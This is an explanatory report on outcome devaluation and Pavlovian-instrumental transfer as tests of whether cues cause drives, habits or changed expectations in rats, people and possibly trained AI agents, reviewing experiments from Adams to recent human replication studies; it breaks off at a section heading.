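# Outcome devaluation and Pavlovian-instrumental transfer as tests for cue-triggered drives

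## Why a cue can change a choice: the background

Outcome devaluation and Pavlovian-instrumental transfer are procedures from the psychology of learning. Researchers use them to find out why an animal or a person acts differently when a cue appears, and could in principle use them on artificial agents too.

Cartoni, Puglisi-Allegra and Baldassarre (2013), in *The three principles of action*, describe the standard case. A hungry rat hears a tone when food arrives. Later, it learns that pressing a lever yields food. When the experimenter then plays the tone with the lever available, the rat presses faster than it does in silence, although the tone and the lever never occurred together during training.

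One explanation, the expectancy account, is that a cue changes choice by changing beliefs about which outcome is available. Food has come with this tone before, so the rat expects that food is probably around and that a press is more likely to produce it. On this account, the tone doesn't make the rat want food more, just as a lit "open" sign sends people to a shop door without making them hungrier. Cartoni, Moretta and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship Between Specific Pavlovian Instrumental Transfer and Instrumental Reward Probability*, describe a version in which the cue raises the estimated probability that an action will earn its reward.

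The tone may instead have triggered a stored response, much as entering a room makes people reach for the light switch in broad daylight. Although the tone never accompanied the lever, it could have triggered pressing indirectly. While the rat was learning to press, the food from one press came just before the next, so food could become a trigger for pressing. The tone would then bring food to mind, and the thought of food would set off the press, regardless of how good the food was. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (2009) describes the second step, in which the thought of a goal can call to mind the action that obtained it before.

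The tone may instead make the rat want the food more for a moment, so that it works harder even though it expects the same pellets at the same odds. Similarly, someone who knew all along that the bakery was open may go in only after smelling the bread. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this state "wanting", in quotation marks, and says it is often a temporary peak of desire triggered by a cue. Berridge distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, which depends on memories and on expectations about what an action will bring.

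### The terms of conditioning

In Pavlovian learning (also called classical conditioning), the experimenter presents a signal, called the Pavlovian cue, and then an event that matters to the animal, called the outcome. The outcome follows the cue whatever the animal does. For example, if a tone is always followed by a food pellet, a rat comes to run to the food tray at the tone, even though running has no effect on whether the pellet drops. *Reframing dopamine*, a study of how Pavlovian and instrumental learning interact, describes such responses as automatic and as arising regardless of any link between the response and the outcome.

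In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. For example, a rat gets a pellet only if it presses a lever, which makes the press an instrumental action. Reinforcement means following an action with a consequence that strengthens it, so a rat that earned pellets by pressing today will press more tomorrow.

If the experimenter disconnects the pellet dispenser, the rat gradually presses less. This is extinction, a word that Bouton's *Glossary* of learning theory uses for both the procedure and the weakening that results. An extinction test is a session in which actions produce no reward. Experimenters withhold the pellets because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing produces them while the tone is on, and its behaviour would then reflect the new lesson as well as the old ones. Because the behaviour fades as the test goes on, the session has to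 be fairly short.

An instrumental action may be goal-directed or habitual. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action produces and on the current value of that outcome, the two criteria used in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013). For example, a person who walks to the kitchen for water, but would not go if they weren't thirsty, is performing a goal-directed action. A habit, the most familiar kind of stored response, is an action triggered by the situation in which it was rewarded, whatever its outcome is now worth.

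### Why training alone cannot decide

Suppose a monkey licks a spout when a light comes on, and juice follows. The monkey may believe it must lick to get the juice, or the light may trigger licking, as Pavlov's signals made dogs salivate, without any belief about licking. Yin, Ostlund and Balleine (2008) use this example in *Reward-guided learning beyond dopamine in the nucleus accumbens* to show that the behaviour would look the same in both cases. They complain that researchers often claim to study goal-directed behaviour without checking whether it is directed at a goal.

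Reinforcement strengthens a behaviour whatever its cause, so animals can learn to do the same thing for different reasons. Three rats could be trained in a box where a lever delivers pellets only while a tone is on. The first might learn that the tone means the lever is working. In the second, the tone might come to trigger the pressing movement. In the third, it might bring on a sudden appetite for pellets. All three would press during the tone, get fed for it and keep doing it. More training would make each rat press more steadily, but neither that nor better cameras would help the experimenter tell them apart.

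A little arithmetic makes the problem plain. It is only bookkeeping, and no claim about how a rat's brain works. Let the strength of pressing be

strength = S + P × V

where S is the strength of any stored response, P is the probability the rat gives to a press being paid, and V is how much the rat wants the food at that moment. Say that in silence S is 1, P is 0.1 and V is 10, which gives a strength of 2. With the tone on, the strength rises to 3. A stored response that went from 1 to 2 would do that. So would an expectation that went from 0.1 to 0.2, or a pull that went from 10 to 20. The experimenter has measured one number and is trying to recover three. To get any further, somebody has to change one of the three quantities on purpose, or arrange the training so that the cue had no chance to affect it.

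### What a reinforcement learning agent is

Reinforcement learning is also the name of a branch of machine learning in which programs improve at a task by trial and error. At each step, such a program, called an agent, receives an observation of its environment, such as an image of the part of a maze in front of it, and produces an action, such as moving left. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that each action is followed by the next state of the environment and a reward. The reward is a single number that indicates how well the agent is doing. A designer might set it to 1 when the agent reaches a coin and 0 otherwise.

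A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It usually gives a probability for each action, such as 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right at a fork. In many current agents, the policy is a neural network, which is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019) writes such a policy as μ(y, θ), which gives the probability of each available action from the observation y and the weights θ. Training changes θ to raise the long-run average reward.

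When an experiment is adapted from rats to programs, the rat's pellet corresponds to the coin, not to the number 1. The coin is the outcome because it is an event in the agent's surroundings that an action can bring about and a signal can precede. The training procedure uses the number to adjust the weights, and in many designs the policy never receives it as an input. Rats and programs also differ in motivation. Dolan and Dayan, who describe animal experiments in terms of reinforcement learning, note that the worth of a state depends on the subject's motivation, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. An artificial agent has nothing like thirst unless the designer builds it in or training happens to produce something that works similarly.

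In this report, a "trained agent" is any artificial system that learned its policy through reinforcement learning, or any language model. Language models are the programs behind chatbots. Developers train them on large amounts of text and then usually train them further. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

Whoever runs a trained agent can freeze its weights, that is, stop adjusting them. The agent then has what *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls a stationary policy, in which the probability of each action in a given state does not change with time. This removes the main problem with an extinction test, because the agent's weights stay the same however many times it meets the unrewarded lever.

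An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour during a test unless the experimenter resets its memory between trials. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes agents that keep an internal state and update it after every observation. These updates continue when the weights are frozen. A language model can similarly use the earlier part of the conversation.

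An experimenter can copy a model's weights to get two models with identical histories, then present the tone to one and silence to the other. This is impossible with rats, which differ from one another and carry the effects of one test into the next.

None of this resolves the ambiguity, however, because training moves the weights towards whatever earns reward, and a changed expectation, a stored response and a raised pull can all earn the same reward. Inspecting millions of weights does not show which of the three training has produced.

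### What counts as a cue-triggered drive

A cue-triggered drive is an increase in activity, or in the pursuit of an outcome, that a cue causes and that neither changed expectations nor a stored response explains. Shard theory, an informal account of how training shapes artificial agents, predicts something similar.

The word "drive" has an older meaning that does not apply here. Bouton defines a drive as motivation arising from a biological need such as hunger, and for much of the twentieth century, as Berridge recounts, psychologists thought of drives as unpleasant states that an animal acts to get rid of. A cue-triggered drive does not require a biological need. It also does not require a feeling, unpleasant or otherwise, so one can sensibly ask whether a program has one. Berridge's "wanting" is the most similar concept, but Berridge ties it to particular brain systems that use the chemical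 messenger dopamine, while the definition above refers only to behaviour and what explains it.

"Cue-produced" means that the effect comes from the cue's past pairing with the outcome. Any sudden noise may make a rat move more, so experimenters must compare the tone with a similar sound that was never paired with food. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which puts Berridge's idea into mathematical form, describes peaks of "wanting" tied to the presence of the cue. The rise should therefore fade once the tone stops, though the definition does not require this.

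The phrase "or in activity" is there because motivation has both directing and energizing effects (Niv, 2007). A tone has a directing effect if it sends the rat to the pellet lever when a sugar-water lever is just as close, and an energizing effect if it makes the rat press whatever lever it has faster. A recent review of addictive disorders, *When cues take the wheel*, makes the same distinction when it describes transfer as a test of how much cues invigorate or bias actions that the subject learned independently.

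The rest of the definition identifies a drive by ruling out other explanations, so the evidence for a drive can only be as good as the evidence against those explanations. Outcome devaluation and Pavlovian-instrumental transfer are meant to provide the evidence against them.

Outcome devaluation tests for the stored response. After training, the experimenter makes the food less wanted, away from the lever, and then gives the rat the lever in an extinction test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) explains that because the food lost its value without the rat pressing for the devalued food, continued pressing cannot reflect what the food is worth now. In the arithmetic above, devaluation sets V to 0, and the strength of pressing in silence falls from 2 to 1. If the tone strengthens a stored response, it still adds 1. If it doubles the expectation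 or the pull, it adds nothing, because twice 0 is 0. So if the tone loses its effect after devaluation, it was not simply setting off a stored response, but devaluation alone cannot show whether it was acting on the rat's expectations or on the pull of the food.

The transfer test rules out a narrower version of the stored-response explanation, in which the tone directly triggers the lever press. The rat learns about the tone and the lever in separate training, so it never has the chance to link them directly, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* also points out. An indirect link is still possible, because the tone could make the rat think of food, and that thought could trigger the press. An experimenter can test this by using a tone that predicts pellets and a lever that earns sugar water. The thought of pellets never triggered presses on that lever,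 and expecting pellets is no reason to press for something else. If the tone still makes the rat press faster, the result is harder to explain without a drive.

A rat might still take the tone as a sign that this is a good time for food of any kind, and press more for that reason. Because of the separate training, the experimenter never teaches the rat that the lever works better during the tone, but the rat might infer it anyway. To rule out changed expectations, the experimenter must also measure the subject's beliefs or change them directly, which is far easier with people, who can follow instructions, than with rats.

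## Outcome devaluation as the test for goal-directed action

After outcome devaluation, a rat that presses for the sake of the pellets should press less, while one that is repeating a stored response should press as much as before. Many early psychologists would have expected every rat to keep pressing as before. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes in the 1890s, concluded that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and a response. On this view, as Blaisdell (2017) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, the cat learns nothing about what the response produces. Edward Tolman, however, thought that animals expect particular outcomes. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash and found less attractive sunflower seeds on the tenth run. On the eleventh, they ran more slowly than before, and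 more slowly than rats that had only ever found seeds.

The rats seem to have expected mash. But they had already run the maze once and got seeds for it, so a follower of Thorndike could reply that the seeds had weakened the running directly. Blaisdell raises this objection to similar maze experiments of the period. The devaluation procedure avoids this problem because the animal never receives the spoiled outcome for performing the action.

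### The procedure, step by step

The experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then takes the lever away. The rat gets free pellets, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. After a few pairings, it stops eating the pellets. Because the lever is gone, pressing never leads to a pellet the rat dislikes, so nothing has weakened a stored pressing response. To press less later, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

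A rat that has been ill might also press less because it feels weak or has lost its appetite. The comparison rats should therefore go through the same illness without coming to dislike the food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) injected eight rats straight after a session with sugar solution and eight others six hours later, a delay that had left the value of the sugar intact in earlier work.

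The rat is then tested in extinction, meaning that the lever no longer delivers pellets. If it still did, a rat pressing purely from habit would get a pellet that now disgusts it and press less from then on. Within minutes it would look just like a rat that had held back from the start because it knew what the lever produced. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, makes this point about an experiment by Christopher Adams (1982), in which some rats had earned so many pellets that devaluation no longer affected their pressing in extinction. When the lever delivered pellets again, those rats also pressed less than their controls, so a test with pellets alone would have made them look goal-directed too.

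Pressing declines in extinction even without devaluation, so a drop from the last day of training is not by itself evidence that devaluation had an effect. The experimenter has to compare the devalued rats with the controls, or one action with another, during the same test.

Finally, the experimenter checks that the devaluation worked, either by offering the food or by letting the lever deliver it again. This check matters most when pressing did not fall, because a rat that still likes pellets has reason to keep pressing. In *Instrumental responses become associated with reinforcers that differ in one feature*, Rescorla (1990) reported that by the third pairing every rat refused the poisoned drink after a first lick and finished the safe one. In a second experiment, Rescorla tried to raise the value of a flavour by serving it with sugar. The rats came to favour the action that had earned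 that flavour, but the experiment could not verify that they liked the flavour more, so Rescorla advised caution about the result.

### The first experiments with one lever

Adams's first attempt, in 1980, failed. Rats that had learned, through illness, to dislike sucrose pellets pressed the lever as much in extinction as rats that had not, although they pressed less once pressing earned pellets again. Nelson suspects that the training had already made pressing habitual. Blaisdell instead thinks the early attempts failed because the rats had not tasted the food again after the illness.

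The effect appeared the next year in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), in which Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. By Nelson's account, each rat earned 50 pellets at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. Some rats then fell ill after eating the pellets, while the comparison rats had pellets and illness separately. In extinction, the rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the comparison rats.

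Adams (1982) repeated the test with rats that had earned either 100 or 500 pellets, one for every press. Half of each group ate free pellets in the test chamber and then received lithium chloride. The other half sat in the chamber without pellets and received harmless salt water. Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those with the aversion pressed significantly less in extinction than their controls.

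The controls in this later experiment were weaker than in 1981 because they had never been ill and had eaten no free pellets. The devalued rats might therefore have pressed less because they were wary of a chamber where they had felt sick. The 500-pellet rats count against that explanation, since they fell ill in the same chambers and pressed as much as their controls. But a long-practised response might be harder to disturb, so a comparison within the same rat would be better.

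### Two actions and two outcomes

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla provided that comparison in 1985. As Blaisdell describes it, their rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action always earning sugar solution and the other food pellets. The experimenters then paired one of these foods with a mild toxin and gave the rats both the lever and the chain in extinction. The rats cut back on the action that had earned the food paired with the toxin, but not on the other action. This happened whether the toxin was paired with the sugar or the pellets. Responding was modest throughout, with the published graph showing twenty minutes of testing on a scale of zero to ten responses a minute.

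A general loss of appetite cannot produce this pattern, because it should reduce both pressing and pulling. Weakness, fear of the chamber and dislike of being handled are ruled out for the same reason. The two actions differ in the food each one used to earn, so the rat must have remembered which action earned which food.

Rescorla's 1990 experiment used this design with outcomes that barely differed. Sixteen thirsty rats performed one action for water made slightly bitter with quinine and another for water made slightly sour with hydrochloric acid. The flavours did not seem to affect the rats' response rate, which had averaged 9.7 a minute for plain water and stayed between 9.2 and 10.0 over the four days with the flavours. Rescorla then paired one flavour with illness three times and let the rats choose between the two actions for ten minutes in extinction.

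In that test, the rats made 66% of their responses on the action whose flavour was still safe. The difference between the two response rates fell just short of statistical significance (p between .05 and .10), mainly because individual rats already preferred the lever or the chain. Measured against those initial preferences, the shift was significant (p < .01), with the devalued action's share of responses falling from 50% at the end of training to 34%. Rescorla notes that the effect was smaller than in 1985 and suggests that the dislike of one flavour may have spread to the other because both came in water.

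The rats had learned which action led to which flavour, and nothing in their behaviour during training gave it away. Only devaluation revealed it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A group of rats learns that the left lever earns pellets and the right lever earns sugar water. In a ten-minute extinction test, rats with no aversion press each lever six times a minute. Other rats go through the pellet-and-illness pairings first, and afterwards the experimenter offers each of them 20 pellets. Four outcomes are possible, among others:

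| What is true of the rats | Left presses per minute (pellets) | Right presses per minute (sugar water) | Pellets eaten out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They press for what each lever earns | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| They have lost their appetite for everything | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| They press from habit | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| They never learned to dislike pellets | 6 | 6 | 20 |

An experimenter who measured only the left lever would see a large drop in both of the top rows and might call both groups goal-directed. Presses on the right lever distinguish the two groups. Lever presses cannot distinguish the bottom two rows, so the experimenter needs the consumption check for those.

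Real rats may show a mixture, such as 2 presses on the left and 4 on the right. Illness has reduced presses on the right lever by a third, from 6 to 4. The same general loss would have reduced left presses from 6 to 4, so the further drop to 2 is specific to pellets.

If the left lever delivers pellets during the test, each pellet discourages the rats that press from habit from pressing again. They press 6 times in the first minute, then 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 times in the following minutes. That makes 20 presses in ten minutes, or 2 a minute, the same rate as the goal-directed rats in the top row.

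The goal-directed rats still make 2 presses a minute. In the actual experiments, too, rats often kept working a little for the devalued food, and some researchers took this as a sign of habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cautions that the rat may instead be checking whether the lever still delivers nothing, or may still want the food a little. A reduced rate is therefore good evidence that the food's value affects the action, but the remaining rate is a poor measure of habit.

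### Ways of devaluing an outcome

Each way of devaluing an outcome also changes something else. Illness can give a rat a strong and specific dislike of a food, but it can also make the rat dislike the place where it felt sick. The illness may also not affect lever pressing until the rat has tasted the food again, as discussed in a later section.

A gentler way than poisoning to devalue a food is to let the rat have as much of it as it wants. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson (1998), whose experiment Blaisdell describes, trained rats to press one lever for a salty solution of polycose, a starch-based sugar, and another for a lemon-flavoured one. Just before an extinction test, the rats had free access to one of the solutions for an hour. In the test, they pressed less on the lever that had earned that solution. An hour of drinking also makes a rat fuller in general, so the second outcome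 is even more important for comparison than it is with poisoning. The rat's fresh memory of the food might also affect pressing.

Satiety also wears off, and for years researchers used the method without knowing how long its effect on actions lasted. *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation* (2016) examined how long the effect lasts in rats with two actions and two foods, and whether it depends on the place.

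With people, the experimenter can devalue an outcome by announcing the change. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes a study by Allman and colleagues (2010) in which people learned to earn two make-believe currencies that they could later swap for real money. The experimenters then made one currency worthless, and people worked much less for it. An announcement is quick and can reduce the value to zero, but it also gives people a rule to follow and a hint about what the experimenter expects. Someone who usually acts from habit could remember the rule and stop, so a drop after an announcement shows that people can adjust the action to the outcome's value, not that they ordinarily do.

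Experimenters can avoid some of this by spoiling the outcome itself, for example by adding something foul-tasting to one of two lemonades. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that most devaluation treatments, including free feeding, taste aversion and health warnings, are weak or incomplete by comparison. That seems too sweeping for taste aversion, because Rescorla's rats refused the poisoned drink outright.

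### The second criterion: the action-outcome contingency

Dolan and Dayan's two criteria for goal-directed action predate their review. Blaisdell credits them to Colwill and Rescorla (1986) and to Dickinson and Balleine's *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994). One criterion concerns value. The other is sensitivity to the action-outcome contingency, which is the extent to which getting the outcome depends on performing the action.

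Devaluation tests only for sensitivity to value, and some behaviour passes that test without being goal-directed. A rat that runs to the food tray at a tone may run less once it dislikes the food, even if it doesn't know what running achieves. Similarly, in earlier experiments by Balleine and colleagues, pairing sugar with illness reduced how often rats pushed open the panel in front of the food tray. They attribute such responses, made right next to the food, to a Pavlovian process. In principle, the same problem could apply to Colwill and Rescorla's rats. A lever that a rat has seen alongside pellets throughout training becomes a signal for pellets, and the rat might approach or avoid it depending on whether it still likes them.

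One common way to put a number on the contingency is to subtract one probability from another:

contingency = P(outcome if the rat acts) − P(outcome if it does not)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.05 when it presses a lever, and never gets one in a second when it doesn't press. The contingency is the difference between these probabilities, 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. In contingency degradation, the experimenter adds free pellets. If the rat now also gets a pellet with probability 0.05 in each second without a press, the contingency falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so by Thorndike's rule they should strengthen pressing just as much. But a rat that knows what its pressing achieves no longer has a reason to press, since pressing doesn't make a pellet more likely.

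Colwill and Rescorla (1986) ran this test with a lever and a chain, one earning sugar solution and the other pellets. When they also delivered one of these foods for free, the rats performed the action that earned it less often and kept up the other. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) found that free food reduced both actions, but reduced the one that earned the same food significantly more.

An omission schedule makes the contingency negative, so food comes if the rat holds back, and acting cancels or delays it. Peter Holland (1979) used one to show that running to the food tray is Pavlovian. His rats came to approach the tray during a tone that signalled food, even though doing so meant that no food came. Cartoni and colleagues include omission, where pressing a lever stops food, among the tests that separate goal-directed actions from habits.

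Lever pressing can pass this test. In a study that Nelson describes, Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) trained rats to press two levers for pellets, then began delivering sugar solution every 30 seconds on average. Both levers still earned pellets, but pressing one of them postponed the sugar. Rats with moderate training (120 pellets from each lever) pressed that lever less, but rats with three times as much training did not.

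Unlike the devaluation test, these tests deliver food while the rat is responding, so the rat can learn something new during them. Free pellets may fill the rat up, keep it busy eating, or strengthen whatever it is doing when they drop, such as waiting by the tray. An extinction test on a later day removes the fullness and the distraction, but a habit of waiting by the tray would remain.

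## Habits: what it means when devaluation changes nothing

In Adams's experiment, the rats that had earned 500 pellets kept pressing after the pellets had made them ill. Psychologists usually call this a habit, but the experimenter saw only that pressing did not fall, which can happen without a habit.

A rat may keep pressing the lever after devaluation for reasons other than habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that an animal will keep pressing if it is confused, has not yet learned which action earns which food, or is trying things out because the pellets have stopped. The devaluation may also have failed, or the rat may have learned that pellets cause illness but not apply that lesson in the lever test, which it treats as a different situation.

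### Overtraining and reward schedules in rats

Overtraining means continuing to train an action long after the subject has learned it. In Dickinson's 1985 theory, a rat learns that pressing produces pellets and also forms a direct link from the chamber to the press. This knowledge controls pressing at first, but the direct link takes over with repetition. The effect of extra training in Adams's experiment fits this theory well. However, Watson and colleagues note that later researchers have found the effect hard to repeat when food depends on the number of presses, as it did in that experiment.

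Habits appear sooner on an interval schedule, in which food becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) used a schedule of this kind. A new cycle began every six seconds, and the first press in each cycle had a one-in-ten chance of producing a pellet. A rat that pressed ten times a minute, once per cycle, would earn one pellet a minute on average, and so would a rat that pressed thirty times a minute, three times per cycle. If every press had a one-in-ten chance, as on a ratio schedule, the faster rat would earn three. Dickinson suggested that habits form when behaviour varies so little that the animal no longer experiences a connection between what it does and what it gets, and on an interval schedule that connection is already weak.

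The amount of training does not by itself determine whether an action becomes habitual. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods tend to stay goal-directed even after long training, so the design that gives the clearest evidence of goal-directed action is a poor one for producing habits. Gremel and Costa (2013), whose work Watson and colleagues describe, used ratio and interval schedules to train mice to press the same lever for the same pellets. The mice's pressing was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another.

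The best reason to think that rats insensitive to devaluation still know what the lever earns comes from rats with brain damage. Rats without a working dorsolateral striatum adjust to devaluation after training that makes other rats insensitive. If the other rats had failed to learn what the lever earned, it is hard to see how losing this brain region would help.

Early in training, insensitivity to devaluation may still mean that rats haven't learned what pressing earns. Iguchi and colleagues gave three groups of ten or eleven hungry rats 2, 8 or 16 daily half-hour sessions on their interval schedule, after a few preliminary sessions. They later trained the 16-session group for another 15 days. Each rat had two short extinction tests, one after an hour of free access to the training pellets and one after the same access to ordinary chow. After 2 or 8 sessions, the food the rats had just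 eaten made no detectable difference to their pressing. After 16 sessions, they pressed less after eating pellets than after eating chow, but after 31 the difference was again not significant.

The rats then had five minutes with the familiar lever and one that had never produced a reward. Those with 2 sessions of training showed no significant preference, while those with 31 pressed the familiar lever almost exclusively. Pressing both levers alike does not look like a well-practised response to one of them, and Iguchi and colleagues call this early stage exploration. The 8-session rats are harder to classify, because they preferred the familiar lever but did not adjust to devaluation.

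Earlier studies had found sensitivity to devaluation after very little training, and Iguchi and colleagues suggest that their albino strain may learn slowly. The late result is weaker than the early one because the ten rats tested after 31 sessions had already experienced the lever without rewards when they were tested after 16, and because the researchers analysed the later test separately instead of comparing the two directly. The experiment therefore supports an insensitive stage before goal-directed action better than a habitual stage after it.

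### Overtraining in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported an overtraining effect in people in a brain scanner. Abstract pictures showed which button could earn chocolate sweets or corn chips, and a snack became available every ten seconds on average. One group of 16 trained for 16 minutes on a single day. Another group trained six times as long over three days, and the researchers analysed 15 of them. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and took a three-minute extinction test. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both.

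In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce such an effect, with 304 people in all. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Here the hypotheses are that extra training changed sensitivity to devaluation and that it did not.

| People | Outcome, and how it lost its value | Training compared | Evidence on a training effect |
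|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock; electrodes disconnected | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 to 1 against |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise; earpiece removed | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 1.4 to 1 for |
| 43 | Points; instructions that some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 to 1 against |
| 64 | Snacks; eating one until full | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 to 1 against |
| 51 | Snacks; eating one until full | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 to 1 against |

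The two shock and noise experiments provide little evidence either way. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials per signal adjusted less than those with 4, but those with 96 did not. If habits grow with practice, the 96-trial group should have adjusted less too. The other three experiments provide moderate evidence against an effect of extra training. Both snack experiments closely copied the original but took place outside a scanner. In the first, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group, and was just as sensitive to devaluation. People in all five experiments still made some responses for the devalued outcome, which could reflect habit, but extra training did not reliably increase them.

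In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) then repeated the snack experiment outside a scanner at four laboratories, with more than 300 people and a preregistered analysis plan. They found no significant effect of training length at any site. When they combined their results with the earlier snack experiments, devaluation had a slightly smaller effect after long training (0.41 standard deviations) than after short training (0.54), but chance could easily have produced the difference. Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment inside a scanner and also found no effect of training length, which counts against the idea that the scanner's noise and stress had helped to create habits in 2009.

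The averages hid large differences between people. Pool and colleagues found that only about a third of people in each group clearly cut back on the devalued snack. They suggested that a single day of training had already made most people's behavior habitual, so more training could have little further effect. An exploratory analysis linked the differences to stress. Worried and discontented people were insensitive to devaluation from the start, while calmer people became insensitive with training.

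Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think the snacks were to blame. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat their winnings straight away, so they could have kept pressing to save some for later, or out of boredom. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that added to people's final payment, and later told them that one of the two would cost them money. Among 107 people, training again made no significant difference to the average effect of devaluation, but this time 71 cut back strongly on pressing, and most of the other 36 cut back a little. Strong adjustment was more common after three days of training (40 of 52 people) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what overtraining should do. Stress made no difference.

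Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier snack data and found that people whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen least also tended to change their pressing least. The correlations were small, at 0.20 in the four-laboratory data and 0.28 in the scanner data. Failed devaluation therefore probably explains some of the persistent pressing, but these correlations do not show that it explains most of it. The announcement about money, like similar instructions, may also have helped people override a habit.

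*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, a 2025 study, weakened the link between action and outcome instead of the outcome's value, and did not detect habits after three days of training either. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone app, on the reasoning that habits depend on familiar surroundings and on practice spread over time. Longer training with the app did make people less sensitive to devaluation. The laboratory failures may therefore be due more to short, concentrated training in an unfamiliar room than to an inability to form habits.

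### Stored values and computed values

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that insensitivity to devaluation arises because the brain can choose an action without working out what it will lead to. In this model-free control, each action has a stored value that changes only with experience of that action. In a trial that ends when the food arrives, the update is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η × (r − Q(a))

where Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward that has just followed it, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the full rule, which also adds the value of the best action available next.

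Model-based control computes the value when it is needed. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by that outcome's present value, then adds up the results:

value(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Suppose a press can lead to one of two states, pellets or sugar water in the tray. The left lever leads to pellets 80% of the time and sugar water 20% of the time, and the right lever does the reverse. Each food is worth 10, so after training both methods give each lever a value of 10. The experimenter then makes pellets worthless to the rat while it is away from the levers. The model-based value of the left lever becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, and that of the right lever becomes 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so a model-based rat will favour the right lever from its first press afterwards.

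The model-free values are both still 10, because the rat has not pressed either lever since the pellets lost their value. In the extinction test, with η at 0.1, the first unrewarded press on either lever lowers that lever's stored value from 10 to 9. Pressing therefore fades on both levers, and the rat never learns to avoid the one that used to earn pellets. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, explain that relying on stored values saves an animal time and a lot of computation, because it can look up a value instead of planning. The stored value is also usually right if circumstances are stable, as they are during long training.

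An animal could pass the devaluation test without planning step by step, by using a successor representation. This is a set of predictions about which states will follow, stored separately from the values of those states. In the example, the rat would store predictions for pellets and sugar water of (0.8, 0.2) for the left lever and (0.2, 0.8) for the right. Once pellets are worth 0, multiplying these predictions by the new values gives 2 for the left lever and 8 for the right, the same as planning does.

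When only one step separates the lever from the food, planning and a successor representation involve the same calculation, but over longer sequences their predictions can differ. Suppose the left lever opens a door to a white room, where a dispenser always gives pellets. The experimenter then puts the rat directly into the white room and lets it discover that the dispenser now gives sugar water. A rat that plans can combine the two facts and expect sugar water from the left lever. A rat with a successor representation has stored "left lever, then pellets" without the individual steps, so it keeps expecting pellets until it makes the whole trip again. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, successor representations suit tasks in which the routes stay the same and only the rewards change. Outcome devaluation is such a task, so passing it shows that the subject uses a prediction of the outcome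 and its present value, but not how the subject makes that prediction.

There are also doubts about treating habits as model-free control. Miller and colleagues, as summarised by Watson and colleagues, object that a model-free action still depends on a value, even if outdated. They think repetition alone forms habits, whatever the reward. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in a separate decision task adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the phone-app study, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour.

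That decision task, the two-step task, also has problems. Each first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and either place may give a reward. After an unusual move leads to a reward, someone who plans should often switch to the other first choice, because it is more likely to lead back to the same place. Akam and colleagues simulated a program that did no planning but learned fixed rules, such as "after a reward in this place, make that choice". The standard analyses classified it as model-based.

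### When the lever test seems like a different situation

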